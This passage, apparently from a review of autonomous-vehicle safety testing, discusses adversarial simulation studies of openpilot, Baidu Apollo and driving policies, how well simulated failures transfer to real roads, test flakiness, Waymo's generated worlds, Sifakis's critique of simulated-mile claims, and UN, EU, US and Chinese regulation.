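Warner and colleagues conclude that errors along the road affect the cut-in more than sideways errors do, because they vary more. The greater variation doesn't show this, since the noise model makes errors along the road several times larger to begin with. An error that every crash requires may also hardly vary between crashes, and the necessary shift to the left is a sideways error. Replaying the errors in one direction at a time would be a better test.

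The three groups may also be variants of one kind of failure, because AST kept finding similar collisions. Grouping DiFS failures would be more informative, but nine are too few to group. At the measured rate, finding 300 would take about 130 hours on one rented computer and cost about $155.

The AST adversary caused a collision in all 200 runs when the researchers moved the target distance for the cut-in by 5 metres in either direction. This shows that the weakness does not depend on one exact starting position. Warner and colleagues did not try to repair the planner, so the study did not test whether the groups lead engineers to a fix.

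### An earlier test of openpilot

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) tested Comma AI's openpilot, open-source software that steers, accelerates and brakes on highways under a driver's supervision. By 2019, openpilot was in more than 4,500 vehicles and had driven over 10 million miles.

The researchers ran the software in CARLA, with simulated camera images as input. They varied the weather and the behaviour of five other cars, and counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. They first used multilevel splitting to approach dangerous runs in stages, then trained a normalizing flow to generate more of them. For events with a time to collision of up to 1 second, random simulation would have needed about 100 times as many runs as this method for the same precision, counting the runs the method used for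 learning.

About 1 run in 10,000 was dangerous, or one event every 1,250 miles. The reference estimate used 160,000 random runs, which would contain about 16 such events, so its margin of error is about half the estimated rate.

PCA worked well here because the researchers applied it to the driving conditions rather than to sequences of sensor errors. It produced four groups of failures, each combining direct sun or rain with a low or high speed difference between the cars. Under their model, a typical failure in rain was twice as likely as a typical failure in direct sun, so engineers could rank the problems by likelihood.

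Because openpilot's code is public, Norden and colleagues could also investigate the cause. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner did not account for this uncertainty and relied on the average position estimate, which had moved too far forward, so it accelerated into the car. A test that only shifts positions, like the truck test, would not check how a planner handles reported uncertainty.

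The rate of one event per 1,250 miles is not a good estimate for real driving. It would imply about 8,000 such events in openpilot's first 10 million miles, but Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with openpilot used. The tests also had no driver to take over and left out the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The researchers suggested improvements but did not test any.

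### From failures to patches in Baidu Apollo

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, repaired some of the failures they found. They tested Apollo 7.0, open-source software for driverless cars from the Chinese company Baidu. They first read the planner's code, which a black-box search would not use, to find which situations it distinguishes, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, and how it switches between them. They combined 30 of the 80 possible switches with 32 ways one other vehicle could behave. A genetic algorithm then varied that vehicle's position, movement and speed, favouring dangerous runs.

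Of 20,635 tests, 520 ended in a hazard, meaning a collision, a car that stopped and stayed stuck, or a car that did not complete a task such as an emergency stop. The researchers used the planner's internal messages to sort the hazards into 156 cases, then traced these by hand to 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown. The method has no disturbance model, so the 520 hazards do not give a failure rate.

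| Type of fault | Root causes | Hazardous runs | Root causes patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings or decision logic | 5 | 240 | 4 |
| Optimisation of the car's path | 6 | 206 | 0 |
| Missing functions | 4 | 74 | 0 |

Some of the faults were small. In one, the planner allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were at most 3.8 metres apart, but the measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the car never changed lanes and did not reach its destination. In another, the car planned a new route after its front had crossed the line at a stop sign. The software no longer treated this as a stop-sign situation, so it never removed the virtual wall it had placed there to make the car stop.

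Kim and colleagues patched both of these faults and two others. The hazards disappeared, and they saw no obvious side effects, although they give few details of how they checked. The four faults account for 186 of the 520 hazardous runs.

Collisions were harder to fix. Three of the four root causes of collisions were in the path optimisation, which the researchers didn't change because doing so might cause new failures elsewhere. In one case, the software reliably detected a stopped car from 20 metres away and needed only about 6.5 metres to stop, but it still hit the car because the optimiser prioritised a comfortable ride over hard braking.

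In a nine-hour comparison, SafePlanner found ten distinct faults and random testing found four. Removing either the code-based scenarios or the genetic algorithm reduced the number to seven. Kim and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Before repairing a failure, engineers should check that the simulator did not cause it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a real defect only if it occurs in three different simulators. The truck, openpilot and Apollo studies each used only one simulator. For Apollo, tracing the fault to the code gives some evidence that the simulator did not cause it. The truck study has no such evidence, but rerunning its nine DiFS collisions in a second simulator would take little computing time.

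### Training on failures

Developers can try to fix a neural network driving policy by retraining it on situations that make it fail, since there is usually no single line of code to correct. In *adversarial training*, the policy and the adversary take turns learning, so the adversary keeps searching for remaining weaknesses. It is important to check whether the policy becomes safer in general or only learns to handle that adversary.

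Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a policy to turn left across oncoming traffic in a simple simulator. They model the task as a two-player POMDP, in which neither the policy nor the adversary receives the full state. The adversary adds small errors to the policy's information about the car's own movement and the six nearest vehicles. It is rewarded only for collisions and plans over many steps. It needs access to the policy's network to calculate the errors, so this is not a black-box attack.

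During training, the policy must react similarly with and without the errors, and when there are no errors it must avoid actions that the adversary's network rates as likely to end in a collision. The table gives collision rates in the left turn for this policy and two others, one with ordinary training and one, called DARRL, trained against an adversary that plans only one step at a time.

| Maximum error | Ordinary training | DARRL | Fan and colleagues' method |
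|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.03 | 64.6% | 42.8% | 25.5% |
| 0.05 | 93.5% | 31.8% | 12.8% |

Adversarial training helped greatly with the larger errors, but the ordinary policy did best with the smallest errors. Fan and colleagues claim a success rate at least 27.9% higher than that of the best earlier methods, but this is true only for the two larger error sizes.

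In the last two rows, the collision rates of both adversarially trained policies fell when the adversary's error limit rose from 0.03 to 0.05. This is unexpected, because an adversary with the higher limit can still use all the smaller errors and so should do at least as much damage. Either the researchers trained separate policies for each error size, or the stronger adversary missed some effective attacks, in which case 12.8% understates the danger.

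The comparison favours their own policy because it had trained against this type of adversary. DARRL had not, but it still collided about a third as often as the ordinary policy at the largest error size. This suggests that protection against one kind of error sequence can partly carry over to another, though DARRL also differs from the ordinary policy in other ways.

Fan and colleagues also tested their own policy with other kinds of errors, including random noise, but reported only how much the policy's acceleration changed, not collisions. They also varied the traffic density but kept the same kind of adversary and the same left turn.

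### Adversaries that the policy has not met

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) provides a better test of whether the gains carry over. Its method, ADV-0, changes how another road user moves in traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. Training repeats these steps:

1. A network trained on real traffic proposes several paths for the other road user.
2. The method estimates how well the driving policy would do against each path by comparing it with the policy's recent drives. This avoids a full simulation.
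3. It picks one of the paths, usually a harmful one, and the policy trains against it.
4. At intervals, it adjusts the network to propose harmful paths more often, with a penalty for departing too far from normal traffic.

The ideal adversary would choose a path $y$ with probability

$$P_{\text{adv}}(y) \propto P_{\text{traffic}}(y)\, e^{-J(y)/\tau}$$

where $J(y)$ is the driving policy's total reward against that path. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the adversary favours harmful paths. When it was close to zero, the adversary almost always chose the worst path and the policy learned less.

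The researchers then tested the policies against three adversaries that ADV-0 had not used in training. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a crash, averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Traffic in the test | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with ADV-0 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 15.9% | 24% |
| ADV-0's own adversary | 37.4% | 28.9% | 23% |
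| CAT, another adversary | 36.8% | 27.1% | 26% |
| SAGE, another adversary | 33.9% | 26.3% | 22% |
| An adversary based on simple rules | 31.0% | 21.7% | 30% |

The reduction was about as large against unfamiliar adversaries as against ADV-0's own, so the policies had learned more than how to handle one opponent. They also crashed less in ordinary recorded traffic. But all of these adversaries change the paths of other road users, so the tests do not show whether the training helps with other problems, such as sensor errors or a flooded road.

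The researchers also tested policies in risky scenes picked from real recordings, with other traffic reacting to the car. Near misses occurred in 63% of runs after training with ADV-0, compared with 90% after training on recorded traffic. More frequent crashes, which don't count as near misses, are unlikely to explain the lower figure, since the average shortest time to collision was also longer with ADV-0, at 0.99 seconds instead of 0.59.

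The paper also proves a lower limit on the policy's reward in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

Here $J_{\text{adv}}$ is the reward against the adversary, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $D$ measures how much the adversary's behaviour differs from the traffic model. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, the last term is about $140\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}$. The guaranteed reward is above zero only if $D$ is below about 0.00005, meaning the adversary hardly differs from normal traffic, so the crash tests are much stronger evidence than this guarantee.

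Training with ADV-0 also reduced crashes in two existing planners that had learned from recorded driving. One planner's crash rate fell from 35.7% of runs to 26.3%, and the other's fell from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both planners crashed often to begin with, so the same training might help much less with a planner like Torc's, which had no collisions in 2,000 random runs. The researchers did not test ADV-0 on a commercial system.

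## Do simulated failures predict failures on real roads?

Simulated failures sometimes recur with a real vehicle, but few of the studies described so far tested this. In a 2020 study that did, a real car behaved unsafely in five of eight track runs that repeated simulated failures, and safely in 14 of 15 that repeated safe simulations. Both figures come from one driving system at one intersection.

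### Four ways a simulation can mislead

The simulated vehicle may move differently from the real one. One of the faster simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used relies on a bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. Even small errors in such models can change whether a test ends in a collision. The car in the crosswalk test, travelling at 11.2 metres per second, needs 9.0 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and 10.5 metres at 6. If the real car brakes at 7 but the simulated car brakes at 6, the simulated car hits a pedestrian 10 metres ahead whom the real car would not hit.

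Simulated sensor data may also be unrealistic. Simulated lidar can return fewer points than a real sensor, so the perception software may miss a pedestrian in simulation whom it would detect on a real road. Simulators that don't generate sensor data can't reveal perception failures.

Simulated road users may do things that real ones hardly ever do. If their behavior makes a crash physically unavoidable, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a false rejection.

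Finally, the same test may give different results when testers repeat it. Software engineers call such a test *flaky*.

An adversarial search can make these errors worse, because it looks for the easiest way to cause a crash, which may be to exploit a simulator error. Suppose a real weakness needs disturbances that occur in 1 run out of 100,000, while a fault in the brake model causes a crash in 1 run out of 1,000. AST would return the false crash because it is 100 times as likely, and mode collapse could then keep the search from finding the real one.

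### Simulated failures on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway, then walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian starts, how far she walks before stopping and how long she hesitates. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of her. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so unsafe runs include near misses.

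About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat with a real Lincoln running Baidu's Apollo 3.5 and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. "Marginal" cases were safe in simulation but close to unsafe ones.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

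On the track, 62.5% of the runs of the two cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, though Fremont and colleagues describe this figure as a share of cases. Each of the two cases led to at least one unsafe run. One of the unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy.

The percentages are rough because there were so few runs. Even if all the runs were independent, the true share for the unsafe cases could be anywhere from 24% to 91%. The simulation was still informative, because a split this uneven would have occurred less than 1% of the time if its results had been unrelated to those on the track.

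A matching result does not prove that the simulator reproduced the right fault. Two track runs of the same case were unsafe for different reasons. In the collision, the perception software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the other run, the planner kept switching between letting the pedestrian pass and going first. Planning errors caused four of the six unsafe runs. The other two were the collision and a run in which the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

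The track tests were not exactly repeatable either. In five runs of one marginal case, the shortest distance to the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, compared with 4.8 metres in simulation. This was partly because a person had to start the dummy when a countdown ended.

To separate such timing errors from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the dummy's actual movements from the track. They compared the car's paths using the *Skorokhod distance*, which measures the largest deviation between two paths in space or time. A path that is 1 metre off at one point, or 1 second late throughout, has a distance of 1. The average distance between the real path and the simulated ones was 5 to 11, depending on the run. Between the five simulations of the same run, which should have been identical, the average was 1.1 to 3.7. They conclude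 that their simulator could identify useful track tests but was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

### Failures that the simulation missed

Repeating simulated failures on a track reveals how many are false, but not how many real failures the simulator misses. The share of all cases that are unsafe in reality is

$$P(U_{\text{real}}) = P(U_{\text{sim}})\,P(U_{\text{real}} \mid U_{\text{sim}}) + P(S_{\text{sim}})\,P(U_{\text{real}} \mid S_{\text{sim}})$$

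where $U$ stands for unsafe and $S$ for safe. With the track results, the first term is 0.02 × 0.625, or 1.25%. If 1 in 15 of the cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe in reality, the second term would be 6.5%. Most of the real danger would then lie in cases that the simulator had cleared.

That 1 in 15 is probably too high for typical safe cases, because two thirds of the runs came from marginal ones. But the second term is larger than the first whenever more than 1.3% of the safe cases are unsafe in reality. To rule that out by the 3-divided-by-$n$ rule, testers would need about 235 track runs of randomly chosen safe cases without an unsafe result. About eight people took half a day to set up the track and another half day to do around 25 runs, so 235 runs would take more than a week.

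The equipment also limits what testers can check. The search found other unsafe cases, in which the pedestrian started late, but the researchers did not choose them because they were harder to stage.

### Adversarial textures and a small real car

*Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, 2023) aims to reduce the sensor gap by learning the simulator from photographs. It uses a neural radiance field, a network that learns a scene's shapes and colours and can then produce images of it from new viewpoints.

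1. They photographed the place where the car would drive and trained a network to reproduce it.
2. They added objects to this learned scene, such as small cars and fire hydrants.
3. They adjusted the objects' colours to push the car as far as possible from its lane centre.
4. They moved the recoloured objects to the original setting and let the car drive there.

The third step uses the driving policy's internals to calculate how each colour affects the steering, so this is not a black-box test. The test also has no disturbance model.

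The original setting was either CARLA or an indoor track with a remote-controlled model car. For the model car, the researchers added a flat square pattern, inserting it into the car's camera feed in one test and showing it on a monitor beside the track in the other. The table gives the total deviation from the lane centre, which can be compared only within a row.

| Setting | No added pattern | Random pattern | Optimised pattern in the learned scene | Optimised pattern in the original setting |
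|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight | 1,166 | 1,193 | 2,347 | 1,702 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 1,476 | 4,105 | 2,101 |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 1,158 | 4,125 | 2,240 |
| Model car, pattern inserted in camera feed | 48 | 46 | 157 | 248 |
| Model car, pattern on monitor | 48 | 47 | 157 | 76 |

In CARLA, 28% to 45% of the extra deviation remained after the move. The strong result with the model car is less convincing than it looks, because the camera never filmed the pattern. When the camera filmed a monitor displaying the pattern, the average deviation rose only from 47 to 76, with a standard deviation of 48. If that average covers five attempts, as in the other tests, chance could explain the increase. The car did sometimes leave the track, and the researchers suspect that the monitor changed how the pattern looked. The tests also used a model car indoors, so the results may not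 hold for a full-size vehicle in daylight.

### When the same test gives different results

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reported significant differences between repeated CARLA runs with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. Estimates of how common such flakiness is vary widely. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a study by Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA are potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1% to 5%, depending on what counted as a failure.

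*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency as causes of differences between repeated runs of the same simulation. Concurrency means that parts of a program run at the same time and may finish in a different order. The driving software can also cause differences. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, so they attribute the differences between their repeated simulations to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator.

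Testers often discard flaky tests, as the 2022 study did, but this can remove real failures. Suppose a search runs 1,000 scenarios once each, and each scenario leads to a crash in 5% of runs. The search records about 50 crashes. If the testers repeat each of those scenarios once, only two or three crash again, and the other 47 or so look like false alarms. But a 5% chance of crashing would be dangerous on a real road, where the software's timing also varies. It is better to repeat each failure many times and report how often it recurs.

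Flakiness also distorts the search for the most likely failure. If a crash needs an ordinary disturbance plus a timing glitch that happens once in 1,000 runs, AST counts only the disturbance's probability, so it overestimates the probability of that path by a factor of 1,000.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* suggests that a result is less likely to be flaky if two simulators both produce it. However, both simulators may model pedestrian movement incorrectly in the same way. Simulators sold as fully deterministic can also repeat the same wrong result every time.

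### A result that depended on how collisions were detected

A published result may also fail to hold up when other researchers repeat the tests in the same simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated a 2023 study by Haq and colleagues of a reinforcement learning method called MORLOT. At each step, MORLOT chose one of 17 small changes to the car ahead, a pedestrian or the weather, to try to make the driving policy Transfuser violate six requirements in CARLA, such as staying in its lane and avoiding collisions. The 2023 study found that MORLOT did better than random testing.

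Giamattei and colleagues found a setting in the code that changed how the tests detected collisions. The program could detect them with simulated sensors, but by default it counted a collision only if the measured distance between two objects fell to zero. In many collisions, that distance stayed just above zero. The default hardly affected MORLOT, whose code set the distance to zero after a collision, but it hid most of the collisions that random testing caused.

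The researchers ran each method 20 times on each of three routes, for four hours at a time. The table shows the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, collisions detected by sensors | Random, collisions detected by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When sensors detected the collisions, random testing did as well as MORLOT. Giamattei and colleagues suggest that MORLOT learned poorly because it pursued several goals at once and had to divide continuous values, such as speeds, into coarse steps. They then built a version with a single goal and a neural network, which did significantly better than random testing. Reinforcement learning can therefore help, but comparing it with random testing means little unless both methods detect failures in the same way.

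### Generated worlds

Conventional simulators contain only what engineers have modelled or what cars have recorded. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and matching lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data like that of its own sensors.

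Engineers can control the generated world in three ways. They can change the vehicle's driving, for example to test whether it could safely have continued instead of giving way. They can move other road users or alter the road layout. They can describe a change in words, such as snow or a different time of day. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that includes lidar.

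Simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive produce poor images when the tested vehicle strays too far from the recorded route. Waymo says its model stays realistic when this happens. The model can also create scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street.

Waymo's announcement includes videos of simulated scenes but no measurements of their accuracy. One scene shows a flooded street, and two months after the announcement, a Waymo car encountered a real flooded road, which led to a recall. Simulated floodwater is useful only if engineers test the driving software on it and it looks the same to the software as real water. The announcement doesn't report how the software performed in the flood scene.

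Waymo could measure the model's accuracy for ordinary scenes by generating the sensor data for a drive that its cars have already recorded, running the driving software on both versions, and counting how often the software makes a different decision. This is harder for a tornado, because its cars may never have recorded one. Dashcam footage helps with the camera images, but the model still has to generate the lidar data.

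A generated scene also doesn't come with a probability, so engineers can't include a failure in a tornado in an estimated failure rate.

### Sifakis's objection to simulated miles

Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, rejects such totals as evidence of safety. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an October 2026 interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 肖 (2026) asked him about an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He answered that it made no sense technically.

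His first reason was that simulated miles mean nothing unless the developer links them to real driving and states the conditions, such as weather, roads and vehicle configuration. The second was that there is no theory of *coverage* for driving that would let testers show they have tested every kind of dangerous situation.

How much simulated miles show about safety depends on how closely they match real driving, as a rough calculation illustrates. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives the standard for safety-critical tasks as about one failure per 100 million hours. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating that rate takes 300 million hours without a failure. At 25 miles per hour, 10 billion simulated miles take 400 million hours, which would be enough if every simulated mile were worth one real mile and the software never changed. If most of those miles repeat similar trips in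 good weather, they could be worth far less.

Coverage is easier to define for ordinary software, where testers can check which lines of code their tests have run. Tests of a driving policy have to cover road layouts and the movements of everyone on them. Ten layouts, five kinds of weather and four other cars with ten possible speeds each already make 500,000 combinations. In the interview, Sifakis suggested testing about 15 driving manoeuvres separately and then in combination, and he considers testing the combinations harder. With 15 manoeuvres, there are 210 ordered pairs of different manoeuvres.

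Testers would need far fewer cases if passing a difficult test meant that a vehicle would also pass easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues call this property rationality. They tested eight openly available driving systems for rationality and for determinacy, which means that a system that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point also completes it from any intermediate point. Most of the systems lacked at least one of these properties. A policy that passes an adversary's hardest cases may therefore still fail an easier one. Without determinacy, starting a simulation in the middle of a run, as Foresee and the backward algorithm do, may also give misleading results.

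A pass can also be uninformative because the scenario didn't require the car to react. Li, Sifakis and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a green light at a speed that lets it drive straight through, so it would pass whether or not it had detected the light.

Developers' main arguments for simulation are practical. It can cover events too rare or too dangerous for road tests, and engineers can use it to check a new version of a driving policy before that version carries passengers.

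These arguments are compatible with Sifakis's objection, which is about claims that a vehicle is safe. A simulated crash that engineers can trace to a fault in the code is useful even if nobody knows how much the tests cover. Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate without a list of every dangerous situation, but its traffic model needs the same link to real driving that Sifakis demands.

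He does not reject simulation altogether. He is chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. The company intends to check its simulations of passenger pick-ups and drop-offs against tests with real vehicles. His role gives him an interest in promoting this approach, but that doesn't weaken the argument about coverage.

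### What regulators require

UN and EU rules already require manufacturers to link simulation results to reality. UN Regulation 157, the 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation, especially for situations that are difficult to create on a track or road. Manufacturers must show what the simulator can do, that it is valid for the situation being tested, and how its results correlate with physical tests.

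The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, sets out a more detailed credibility assessment, which covers the simulator's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Manufacturers must compare simulated results with physical ones and describe the remaining uncertainty. The comparison by Fremont and colleagues is this kind of evidence, but a manufacturer would need far more than 23 track runs to cover a city.

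The United States has no equivalent federal performance standard yet. According to a Streetsblog opinion piece, NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first such standards for automated vehicles. The piece argues that they should require manufacturers to demonstrate what a vehicle does in exceptional situations, such as when a police officer's signals contradict a traffic light. Sifakis criticises the American system for relying on statistics that manufacturers choose to publish, without clear rules for how to prove safety.

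In August 2026, China issued a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Sifakis told 肖 that China's approach of setting rules and testing for compliance may slow development but will be an advantage in the long run. A draft revision of China's road traffic law, also submitted in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer liable to penalties for traffic violations while the automated driving function is active.
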